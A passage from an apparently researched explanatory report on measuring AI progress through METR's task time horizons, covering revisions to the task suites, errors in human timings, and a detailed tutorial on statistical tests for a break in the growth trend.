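| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Only one of these seven new horizons, that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, lies outside the model's old confidence interval. But the horizons of both 2023 models fell and those of all five 2025 models rose, a pattern that matters for the trend.

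Six of the seven were frontier models (Opus 4 never set a record). A least-squares line through those six has a doubling time of 172 days with the TH1 horizons and 137 days with the TH1.1 horizons. METR's own figures for models since 2023 fell by almost the same amount, from 165 days to 131, even though METR fitted somewhat different models on each suite. The drop therefore comes from the measurements rather than from which models METR included. Replacing only the two GPT-4 horizons with their TH1.1 values shortens the six-model doubling time from 172 days to 145, so most of the apparent speed-up comes from two old models with horizons of a few minutes.

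METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but this seems to have had little effect. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, GPT-4o's horizon went from 6 minutes to 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

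This means that a reasonable change of tasks can move the doubling time by 35 days. The 131-day figure may still be right, since METR considers TH1.1 the better suite and fixing faulty tasks may have uncovered progress that TH1 missed. *METR Time Horizons* takes the revision to mean that progress is much faster, and puts current growth at about tenfold a year. TH1 already implied that rate, with a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024.

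### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their basic equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

As before, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. α is the system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could bend to fit the data but could never fall. All 26 systems share the same f and the same β.

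A second version of their model uses item-response theory, the statistics behind standardized tests, to estimate the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Each task gets its own difficulty, which can be above or below f, and related tasks can be unusually hard or easy as a group. This version also allows for repeated attempts at a task having similar results. In 83% of cases, a system either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, whereas METR's kind of model would predict about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks.

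They compared the methods by fitting each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, rotating until every family had been held out. Both of their versions beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual systems the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the spline comes mainly from pooling the systems.

The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

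A flat stretch in f could make steady progress look like a speed-up. Suppose ability grows at a constant rate, and the horizon doubles every 200 days where f has a slope of 1. If the slope is one quarter between 2 and 30 minutes, each doubling of task length in that range adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty, so the horizon doubles every 50 days. The 3.9 doublings in that range then take 195 days instead of 781. Past 30 minutes, the horizon doubles every 200 days again, but it stays 2.9 doublings above the old trend line.

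The result is a level shift spread over half a year. If this shift had caused the faster trend, growth should have been fastest while models crossed the range and slowed once they left it.

Lee gives METR's horizons for models below, inside and above the range. GPT-3.5 was below it at about 30 seconds, GPT-4 was inside it at 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 was above it at 40 minutes in December 2024. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months, or 6.3 months per doubling. Over the next 14 months, the frontier horizon doubled every 3.4 months, reaching 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's horizons thus grew at about their long-run pace across the flat stretch and sped up after it, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

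The crossing was uneven, though. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, still had a horizon of only about 5 minutes on TH1.1, so most of the rise to 40 minutes happened in the next seven months. Any window that starts in early 2024 includes that rapid rise. Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that the flat stretch didn't cause it. They rescaled their ability estimates to compare them with METR's horizons, and the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Their own horizons were a visibly worse match.

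This happens because METR fits each model's curve to tasks of every length and forces it straight through the flat stretch. The published horizons therefore roughly track ability, even where they are poor estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The spline gives substantially different horizons for six systems that METR puts between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. Switching to the spline's better estimates would bring the artificial jump into the trend, while using METR's horizons mostly avoids it.

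Nguyen and Fithian are concerned with what a jump in horizon means. They don't attribute the recent speed-up to the flat stretch. They note that their models don't use release dates and say they are not challenging the exponential growth.

Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that benchmarks can rank models but may not show how many times better one is than another, and that without such a scale we can't say whether capabilities are accelerating. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the chart as a measure of intelligence, but less so for forecasting when models will reach a one-month horizon. That forecast only needs the trend in human time to continue, whether or not each doubling is an equal step in ability. The flat stretch shows that the trend might not continue, because the difficulty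 of the next doubling depends on the tasks in it.

### Errors in the human times

The scale also depends on how long people take to do the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR for using contrived tasks and for timing a very small, biased sample of people from its own circle. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) also concedes that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, and that using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise average times by about 25%. These are good reasons to distrust a claim that a model has a four-hour horizon. Whether they affect the doubling time depends on how the error varies with task length.

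Suppose a task that truly takes t minutes goes into the data as

recorded time = c × t^γ

Taking logarithms gives log2 c + γ × log2 t. Every log horizon changes in the same way, so a true trend with slope b has a measured slope of γ × b, and the measured doubling time is the true one divided by γ. The constant c only moves the line up or down. If METR's workers were slow only on long tasks, γ would be above 1 and progress would look faster than it was.

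Kwa and colleagues seem to have encountered an error that varied with task length. They got a shorter doubling time from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems with estimated lengths, than from their own tasks. They attributed the difference to the length estimates, which they thought were too low for the easier problems.

On METR's suite, a moderate error of this kind has little effect on the long trend. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a span of 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are right and the longest are twice what they should be, with the error growing smoothly between them, γ is 1.075, and a true doubling time of 200 days would be measured as 186. For a true doubling time of 196 days to be measured as 131, γ would have to be 1.5. If one-minute tasks were timed correctly, METR would then have to record a one-hour task as lasting nearly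 eight hours. In METR's data, 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of the estimated true time.

ErnestScribbler's robustness check of November 2026 supports this. It tested how three neglected problems affect the trend: people who tried a task and failed, tasks that only a few people completed, and tasks where METR had to estimate the time because nobody succeeded. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while horizons changed far more. Counting failed attempts, for instance, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. These increases differ by only a fifth of a doubling, so even if the largest fell on the newest model and the smallest on the oldest, the slope of a trend spanning many doublings would hardly change.

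That reassurance is weaker for a short window. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 12 in 346 days, doubling every 97 days. If tasks rated at one hour are rated correctly but those rated at 12 hours really take six, the horizon rose sixfold and the doubling time was 134 days. METR reports a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

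The error could also go the other way. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, the bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. Those people would probably have finished faster than the workers on easier tasks would have, making the recorded times for long tasks too short. Then γ would be below 1, and true progress would be faster than METR estimated.

### The top of the scale

Long tasks are the weakest part of the scale, and they matter most for short-window forecasts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. None of TH1.1's tasks lasts more than 30 hours, and the lengths of most of its long tasks are estimates. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), only 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

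Random errors in task length affect recent horizons more than older ones. METR estimated the effect by adding noise to the task times, measuring how each horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This correction made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5 but lowered Opus 4.6's by 25–40%. A cruder check, which treats every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10–15% and older ones by less. Both corrections lower the end of the trend line and barely change the beginning, so they lengthen the doubling time. Neither correction is precise. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

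A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. The drop in Opus 4.6's horizon when METR leaves out the public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. METR thinks the improvement is genuine because Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimization tasks. But a suite with different research tasks would have put the newest point on the chart at a different horizon.

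In March 2026, METR corrected another error that varied with model ability. Its fitting procedure penalized β², which made every success curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at too long a task length for a strong model, which passes most of the suite, and at too short a length for a weak model, which fails most of it. The penalty therefore overstated strong models' horizons and understated weak models' horizons, which made growth look too fast.

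The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Cutting the horizons of all four 2025 models in the six-model fit by the full 20% would lengthen its TH1.1 doubling time from 137 days to 145. The mistake is therefore far too small to explain the difference in doubling time between the long and short windows.

The choice of curve also matters, though less than one might expect. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), one reader argued that the wide interval for Opus 4.5 ruled out reliable conclusions. Another replied that many curves besides the logistic fit the data reasonably well and still give exponential growth. METR's later comparison of methods mostly supports the reply, since Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across methods and other models' horizons generally varied less.

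How much one uncertain point affects the fit depends on the window. The table adds Opus 4.6 to the six frontier models from the earlier fit. It uses the January TH1.1 horizons for those six, and the middle and both ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

| Assumed horizon for Opus 4.6 | Doubling time, five models since February 2025 | Doubling time, seven models since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 154 days | 142 days |
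| 12 hours | 109 days | 132 days |
| 66 hours | 70 days | 116 days |

With the short window, moving a single model's horizon from one end of its uncertainty range to the other more than doubles the doubling time. With the longer window, it changes the doubling time by 26 days. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because METR's errors are correlated across models and partly cancel when we compare models. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, it would also fall just short of Opus 4.5's, and Opus 4.6 would no longer count as a frontier model. Without it, the four models from 2025 give a doubling time of 120 days. That is still much shorter than the doubling time since 2019, and it comes from horizons between one and five and a half hours, where TH1.1 has more tasks that distinguish between models.

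The evidence for a further speed-up in early 2026 is much weaker. In April 2026, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact, and METR's own staff were warning people not to take the latest results too literally. METR's later warning about measurements above 16 hours is another reason to doubt the evidence.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that Mythos Preview had exhausted the suite only at the 50% level, and that plenty of room remained at 80%. The model's 80% horizon is well inside the range of the tasks, so it is easier to measure than its 50% horizon. But the growth in 80% horizons since o3 isn't a clean check on the fast trend, because the old penalty also made the earlier 80% horizons too short.

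More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Longer tasks could also add new distortions. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between human time and difficulty may be unusually flat or steep beyond the current range of task lengths, and that checks that assume a straight line would not detect this.

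TH2 is the first large test of whether the fast trend holds on harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues find a doubling time of 3.6 months, nearly the same as TH1's for models since 2024. That match would be surprising if the fast trend came only from quirks in the January task list. The two suites share METR's general approach, so they could still share a bias. But a shared bias is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which comes from outside METR, also finds a speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics.

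## Statistical tests for a change in trend

Imperfect tasks and human timings explain some of the faster growth since 2024, but probably not most of it. The remaining question is whether recent horizons lie further from a single straight line than chance would explain. Most of the standard tests for this come from economists, who have studied similar problems for decades because economic growth and inflation also change pace. They call a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend a structural break.

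Most of these tests compare two fits. The null hypothesis is that one line describes the whole record, and the alternative is that the line changes at one or more dates. Adding a second line can only improve the fit, even when the trend has not changed, so the tests check whether the improvement is larger than noise would usually produce.

### A date fixed in advance

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, gave the standard test for a single date chosen beforehand. The analyst fits one line to all n points and adds up the squared residuals, the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Call that total S₁. The analyst then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up the squared residuals from both, which gives S₂. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, in *strucchange*, a guide to software for these tests, write the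 statistic as

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / k) / (S₂ / (n − 2k))

Here k = 2, the number of coefficients in each line (a level and a slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is an estimate of the noise. If there is no break and the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, F follows a known distribution.

Take an invented series of 12 models, with horizons in log2 units. One line leaves a residual sum of squares of 4.0, and two lines leave 1.8. Then

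F = (2.2 / 2) / (1.8 / 8) = 1.1 / 0.225 = 4.89

The 5% threshold for 2 and 8 degrees of freedom is 4.46, so an analyst who had chosen the break date in advance would reject the single line. With two coefficients per line, the p-value is (S₂/S₁)^((n − 4)/2), which here is 0.45⁴, or 0.041.

Rejection means the level, the slope or both changed. A one-off jump in horizons can cause a rejection even if the doubling time stayed the same. To test the doubling time alone, an analyst can divide the difference between the slopes of the two separate lines by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic with n − 4 degrees of freedom.

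Chow also covered the case where there are too few new points to fit a separate line. The analyst fits a line to the older points and checks whether the new ones fall further from it than expected. For a single new model, this means checking whether its horizon falls outside the old trend's prediction interval.

The hard part of a Chow test is choosing the break date without being guided by the data. Hansen (1992) uses the oil shock of 1974 as an example. Economists "know" that it slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards, so a conventional test at 1974 uses a date that the data suggested. The start of 2024 has the same problem in METR's series, because the researchers had already seen fast growth in 2024 when they began collecting data on earlier models. Avoiding this problem would require a break date chosen now and data from models released later.

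### Searching for the date

Quandt (1960) used sampling experiments to show that the usual chi-squared distribution no longer applies when the analyst calculates the statistic for every possible date and keeps the largest. With 12 points and at least three on each side, there are seven possible dates. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 30% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share much of their data, so the real rate is lower, but still well above 5%.

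Donald Andrews worked out the large-sample distribution of this maximum in 1993, which is why economists call it the Quandt–Andrews test. It leaves out dates near either end of the series, where a line through a handful of points can fit almost anything. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, published corrected critical values. They apply to the Wald statistic, which for one break is k times F. With two coefficients, the thresholds depend on how much of the series the search covers:

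| Dates searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 4.61 | 5.97 | 9.23 |
| Middle 20% | 7.47 | 9.13 | 12.91 |
| Middle 70% | 10.00 | 11.72 | 15.56 |
| Middle 90% | 11.08 | 12.80 | 16.57 |

The usual choice is the middle 70%. In the invented example, 2 × 4.89 is 9.78, which is below the 10% threshold. So the data that gave p = 0.041 for a date fixed in advance are not significant, even at the 10% level, if the analyst found the date by searching. The result would be significant at 5% if the two lines reduced the residual sum of squares to 1.62 instead of 1.8.

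A statistic of 9.78 would pass if the analyst had committed to searching only the middle 20% of dates, so the range of dates is another choice to make before looking at the data. Looking for a change in trend by eye on a chart is also a wide search, because the viewer considers every date at once.

### When time is the regressor

Andrews's tables assume regressors without a trend, but the regressor in a horizon fit is the release date, which only increases. Zeileis and colleagues note that the conditions behind their tests also exclude trends.

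Kurozumi (2014) explains in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* that the standard tables assume every part of the series adds information about the coefficients in proportion to its length. A trend breaks that assumption. If dates count up from zero at even intervals, the first half of a long series supplies only an eighth of the sum of squared dates. This changes how the test statistics at different candidate dates are correlated, which changes the distribution of their maximum.

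*Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function* (Vogelsang, 1997) extended the largest-F test and its relatives to trends. For a level and a linear trend, with the search limited to the middle 70% of the sample, Kurozumi gives thresholds of 11.07, 12.80 and 16.54 at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels. These are about one unit higher than Andrews's, and the example's value of 9.78 is again below all three.

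With only 12 points, though, the result depends on the convention for estimating the noise variance. Kurozumi divides the residual sum of squares by n, while the Chow formula divides it by n − 4. The difference is trivial with 120 points, the smallest sample in Kurozumi's simulations. With 12, dividing by n raises the statistic from 9.78 to 14.7, which is significant at the 5% level.

That pass is not trustworthy. With n as the divisor, a statistic of 12.80 means S₁ is 2.07 times S₂. A test at one fixed date would produce a ratio at least that large by chance 5.5% of the time, and a search over seven dates must give false alarms more often than that.

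A cruder check needs no large-sample table. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the F-test at any single date is exact, even with a trend. The chance that at least one of seven dates gives a p-value of 0.041 or lower is at most seven times the chance for one date, so the p-value for the whole search is at most 7 × 0.041, or 0.29. This bound is too pessimistic because the seven tests overlap, but it shows how much of the original evidence could have come from searching for the best date.

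Simulation gives a more precise answer. The analyst fits one line to the real data, generates thousands of artificial series by adding random noise to that line at the real release dates, and runs the same search on each. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real data's. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) recommends a resampling version of this procedure even where tables exist, because it has performed better in small samples.

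### More than one break

Progress could speed up more than once, or speed up and then slow down. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method for several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks m, it tries every way of cutting the series into m + 1 stretches of some minimum length, fits each stretch separately, and keeps the cuts with the smallest total residual sum of squares, S(m). The statistic for m breaks against none is

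F(m) = ((S₁ − S(m)) / (mk)) / (S(m) / (n − (m + 1)k))

To find the number of breaks, the analyst tests zero breaks against one, then one against two, and stops when adding another break does not significantly improve the fit. Boldea and Hall suggest using the 1% level at each step when allowing up to five breaks, so that the whole procedure has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

This sequence can stop too early. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, note that a one-break test has trouble detecting two breaks when the first and third stretches are alike. A temporary surge in AI progress would produce this pattern. They recommend first running a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a chosen limit. They also report that finding breaks one at a time works for many regressions but fails for linear trends, so the analyst should estimate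 all the dates together. Kejriwal and Perron, in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, developed a step-by-step test for trends.

A short series can't support tests for many breaks. With 12 points and at least three per segment, there are ten ways to place two breaks and only one way to place three. Three breaks would mean estimating eight coefficients from 12 points, so almost any fluctuation could pass for a change in trend.

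### Drift away from the old trend

The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which Brown, Durbin and Evans introduced in 1975, needs no break date. It goes through the models in order of release. For each one, the analyst fits a line to the earlier models only, forecasts the new horizon, and divides the forecast error by

√(1 + 1/m + (d − d̄)² / Σ(dⱼ − d̄)²)

where m is the number of earlier models, dⱼ are their release dates, d̄ is the average of those dates, and d is the new model's date. The division allows for the fact that a line is less certain further from its data. The results, called recursive residuals, are then added up:

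Wᵢ = (w₃ + w₄ + … + wᵢ) / (σ√(n − 2))

Here w is a recursive residual and σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The sum starts at the third model because fitting a line takes two points. If the trend is constant, the sum fluctuates around zero. If progress speeds up, new models' horizons keep exceeding their forecasts and the sum drifts upwards. Stata's *estat sbcusum* manual gives the 5% boundary as ±0.948 × (1 + 2(i − 2)/(n − 2)), which widens to ±2.84 by the last point.

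That standard is hard to meet with a short series. With 12 points, the ten residuals have to add up to 9.0 standard deviations to cross the boundary at the end. If a speed-up affects only the last five models, those five have to exceed their forecasts by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Each model that exceeds its forecast also steepens the line used to predict the next one, which makes the next forecast harder to exceed.

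Hansen describes CUSUM as essentially a test of the intercept. A steeper time trend causes prediction errors in one direction, so the test can detect it, but it can't distinguish a faster doubling time from a one-off jump. Hansen's alternative checks each coefficient separately, but it too excludes trending regressors.

A second version of CUSUM adds up ordinary residuals from one line through all the data and uses a constant 5% boundary of 1.358. According to Stata's manual, the recursive version is better at detecting early breaks, and this version is better at detecting late ones, which are the ones of interest here. But fitting a trend forces ordinary residuals, unlike recursive ones, to balance between early and late dates, which keeps their running sum close to zero and makes the standard boundary too wide.

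### Segmented regression and BIC

Segmented regression estimates the size of a change along with its date. The simplest form is a line with a kink:

log2(horizon) = a + b·d + c·max(0, d − s) + error

Before the date s the slope is b, and afterwards it is b + c. The analyst tries many values of s and keeps the one with the smallest residual sum of squares. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, then determines whether the kink is worth its extra complexity:

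BIC = n × ln(S/n) + q × ln(n)

S is the residual sum of squares and q is the number of quantities estimated. Lower is better, so each extra quantity has to earn its place by reducing S. It isn't obvious how much a searched-for break date should add to q. In the invented example, with two unconnected lines, the answer decides the outcome:

| The break date counts as | BIC, one line | BIC, two lines | Better model |
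|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −8.2 | −12.8 | two lines |
| one coefficient | −8.2 | −10.3 | two lines |
| three coefficients | −8.2 | −5.4 | one line |

The heaviest penalty has the best theoretical support. Boldea and Hall describe results showing that penalizing each break three times as much as a coefficient recovers the right number of breaks in large samples, and they are surprised that researchers don't use this penalty more. But the proofs don't cover trends with only 12 data points. If the preferred model changes with the penalty, the data aren't enough to determine the number of breaks.

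Another weakness of a kinked line is that it can't jump, so it would fit part of a level shift as a faster slope. It is safer to compare a straight line with a line that jumps, a line that kinks, a line that does both, and a smooth curve. The curve is included because superexponential growth can also make a break test reject a straight line.

### Bayesian change-point models

A Bayesian model gives each possible break date a probability before seeing the data, then updates it:

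P(break at s | data) ∝ P(break at s) × P(data | break at s)

The last term averages over the slopes and levels the analyst considers plausible. The probability of no break is calculated in the same way. The output is a probability that the trend changed, along with distributions for the date of the change and the current doubling time.

This approach accounts for the search over break dates. The strength of evidence for one model over another is roughly e^(ΔBIC/2), where ΔBIC is the difference between their BIC scores. For the example's best date, with no penalty for the search, this is 10 to 1 in favour of a break. But a model with a break at one of seven equally likely dates gets the average over all seven. The other six dates each score at least 1/12, since two lines never fit worse than one. If they all score that minimum, the average is only 1.5 to 1.

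Someone who started at 50% would then put the probability of a break at 60%, and someone who started at 20% would put it at 27%. If neighbouring dates fit almost as well as the best one, the evidence is stronger, up to the limit of 10 to 1.

The result also depends on the prior for the size of the change. If that prior gives much weight to absurd doubling times, such as a few days, most of the breaks it implies will fit the data badly, and the test will tend to favour no break. A result that holds only under one narrow prior deserves little confidence.

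### What capability data violate

All these methods make assumptions that AI time horizons don't meet. Some of the violations create false breaks and others hide real ones.

METR's frontier series have had 9 to 17 models. Large-sample tables can give too many false alarms at that size, as the two versions of the Wald statistic showed. The more common problem is low power, meaning that a test often misses a real change. Suppose 12 models come out six months apart, each horizon has an error of half a doubling, and the doubling time falls from seven months to 4.8 halfway through. A t-test on the slopes at the correct date would detect the change only about half the time, and a search over dates would detect it less often. So failing to find a break is poor evidence that the doubling time was constant. Simulation corrects the false-alarm rate, but only more data or less noise will raise the power.

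METR's frontier models are unevenly spaced in time, with most released in recent years. A rule that excludes 15% of the points at each end therefore concentrates the search for a break on those years, and a break between 2020 and 2022 would be almost impossible to date. Uneven spacing doesn't bias a Chow test at a fixed date. When the date is searched for, the false-positive rate can be too high or too low because the published critical values for trending data assume even intervals. Simulating critical values with the real release dates corrects this.

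Errors shared only by models of similar ability can look like a bend in the trend, whereas errors common to every model don't affect the slope. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, for example, several consecutive models will land above the line. Suppose the correlation between residuals is 0.5 for consecutive models and halves with each further model. In a long series, the average of many residuals would then have three times the variance that the formula assumes, and F would be about three times too large. Corrected for this, the example's F of 4.89 would be about 1.6.

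Shared errors can also hide a real change in trend, because an analyst who treats the errors behind METR's published confidence intervals as independent may attribute the change to chance.

A parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from a fitted model, can handle both problems. It places every model's true horizon on a single trend line, simulates each model's successes and failures on METR's actual tasks, re-estimates the horizons, and runs the break test. Each task needs a simulated difficulty shared by all the models, so that the errors are correlated as in the real data.

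An ordinary fit gives Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 the same weight, although the confidence interval spans 3.7 doublings for Opus 4.6 and only 2.1 for Opus 4.5. When precision varies like this, a Chow test gives more false alarms than its significance level implies if the noisier points are in the shorter period, as they probably are for a recent break, and fewer if they are in the longer one.

Weighted least squares reduces the problem by weighting each point by 1/(vᵢ + τ²), where vᵢ is the variance of that model's measurement and τ² is the ordinary scatter of models around the trend. If τ² were zero, Opus 4.5 would get about three times the weight of Opus 4.6.

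O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values perform poorly when the errors vary in size, and that a "wild bootstrap" does much better. This method fits one line, multiplies each residual by a random number (often plus or minus one), adds the results back to the line, and repeats the search. This keeps noisy points noisy, but it removes any error that neighbouring models share, because each point gets its own random number. The method therefore can't replace the task-level simulation.

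Fitting the trend only to record-setting models favours lucky measurements, and this bias grows as releases become more frequent. The expected measurement error is zero when one model per generation is tested, but with five equally good models, the best result will be 1.16 standard deviations too high on average. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, the frontier horizon will look 1.5 times as long as it is.

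A one-time rise in the number of models tested would therefore produce a false jump, and a steady rise would produce false acceleration. The record rule also removes models that fall below the trend, which makes the remaining points look less noisy and inflates F. A very lucky record can temporarily have the opposite effect by keeping later models out.

An analyst can check the effect of selecting only record-setting models by simulating every model that METR has measured, with the frontier growing at a constant rate, and adding measurement error. The analyst then runs the test on only the simulated models that set records. If constant growth often produces an F statistic as large as the one from the real data, the selection rule could explain the apparent break. This is better than fitting all the models, which would avoid the selection but mix in small, cheap ones that were never meant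 to be the best.

### Trend plus noise, or a random walk

Even a perfect correction for measurement error leaves a deeper difficulty. The tests so far treat horizons as points scattered around a fixed line:

yᵢ = a + b·i + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the log2 horizon of the i-th model. A model that does unusually well gives no reason to expect the next one to do so. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

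yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + b + uᵢ

In this case, each surprise uᵢ shifts every later value. The first equation describes luck in measurement, while the second describes changes such as a better training method that is used in every later model. Horizon data probably contain some of both.

Under a random walk, long runs of fast or slow growth occur without any break in the trend. Suppose a frontier model appears every four months, horizons double every seven months on average, and each step has a random component with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Over two years, the expected growth is 3.4 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.2. About one two-year period in six would have a doubling time of 5.2 months or less, and about one in 44 would have 4.1 months or less. Someone who searched a long record for its fastest two-year period would find such a run more often.

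With a fixed trend and the same amount of noise, chance affects the apparent doubling time less as the period gets longer. Over four years, growth one standard deviation above average would shorten the apparent doubling time from seven months to 6.3 with a fixed trend, and to 5.6 under the random walk.

A Chow test on a random walk tends to find breaks that aren't there. The path stays above or below any single line for long stretches, so two lines can fit it much more closely. Boldea and Hall warn that a random walk is easy to confuse with a trend that breaks.

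If log horizons follow a random walk, the simplest remedy is to test the growth between consecutive models instead of the horizons themselves. The analyst divides each rise in log2 horizon by the time since the previous model and compares the average rates before and after the date, giving longer gaps more weight. If they instead scatter around a fixed trend, this test wastes information, because each measurement error enters two neighbouring growth rates with opposite signs.

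*Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component* (Perron and Yabu, 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2009) presents a test for analysts who don't know whether the noise around a trend is stationary or a random walk. The test first estimates α, the share of one point's deviation from the trend that carries over to the next. An α of zero means independent noise, and an α of one means a random walk. If the estimate is within 1/√n of one, the method sets it to one. It then subtracts α times the previous value from each observation, which removes most of the carry-over, and tests for a break in what is left. If the break date is unknown, it averages e^(W/2) over the candidate dates, where W is the Wald statistic for each date, and takes the logarithm of that average. The false-alarm rate is nearly the same for both kinds of noise.

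Casini and Perron report that this test has more power overall than competing tests, but it is meant for long, evenly spaced series. With 12 points, 1/√n is 0.29, so the test treats the series as a random walk whenever the estimate of α is above 0.71, and an estimate from so few points could easily fall on the wrong side of that cutoff. For short AI series, simulating both a fixed trend and a random walk and reporting both p-values seems better. A break that is significant only against the fixed trend could be due to ordinary chance gains that carried over to later models.

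### Choosing a test

| What the analyst wants to know | Suitable test | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trend change at a particular date? | Chow test, or a t-test for the slope alone | A date chosen without looking at the data, and independent errors of equal size |
| Did it change at some unknown date? | Quandt–Andrews largest F | A search range set in advance, and trend-specific or simulated critical values |
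| Did it change more than once? | Bai–Perron, starting with the double maximum test | Far more than 12 points, and break dates estimated together |
| Are new models drifting away from the old trend? | CUSUM of recursive residuals | A sizeable run of models after the change |
| Was it a jump, a kink or a curve? | Segmented regression with BIC | All the shapes in the comparison, and a heavy penalty for the break date |
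| How probable is a break, and when? | Bayesian change-point model | Stated priors for the date and size of the change, and results under several of them |
| Did the trend change, if surprises might carry over to later models? | Perron and Yabu's test | A long, evenly spaced series, or simulations of both a fixed trend and a random walk |
| Could shared tasks or record selection have produced the result? | Any of the above on simulated data | Task-level results, and horizons for models that set no record |

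## What the tests find in AI capability data

Nobody seems to have published a Chow, largest-F or Bai–Perron test of AI time horizons, or of any similar measure of AI progress. Researchers have instead compared how well different curves fit or forecast the data, and a few have estimated a break date. Most of this work finds faster progress starting in 2024, but its methods are looser than formal break tests.

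### Curves fitted to METR's horizons

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared the fit of a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The exponential fit far better than the other two. But none of the three curves includes a break, so the comparison could not detect one. METR still cited the comparison in 2026 to explain why it fits an exponential. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

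After o3 came out, METR's revised paper reported that o3's horizon lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). This comparison resembles Chow's check on a single new point and is the closest the paper comes to a formal test, but it can't distinguish a one-time shift in the trend's level from a shorter doubling time. The paper also compared a 172-day doubling time for models since 2023, measured without the shortest tasks, with the 207 days for the full record, and found the difference within the margin of error.

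Growth has stayed fast since then, but more data haven't shown which curve it follows. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits a Bayesian model to individual task results from TH1.1, using four possible trends in ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well. On average, the straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the levelling curve almost never reaches one month. Adding the older models from TH1 produces a visible kink that smooth curves don't fit well, yet the fit scores still barely differ.

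Those scores may be a weak test of the trend. They measure how well the model predicts results left out of the fit, probably one task result at a time. A system's results on its other tasks already show how capable it is, so the trend's shape adds little to the prediction.

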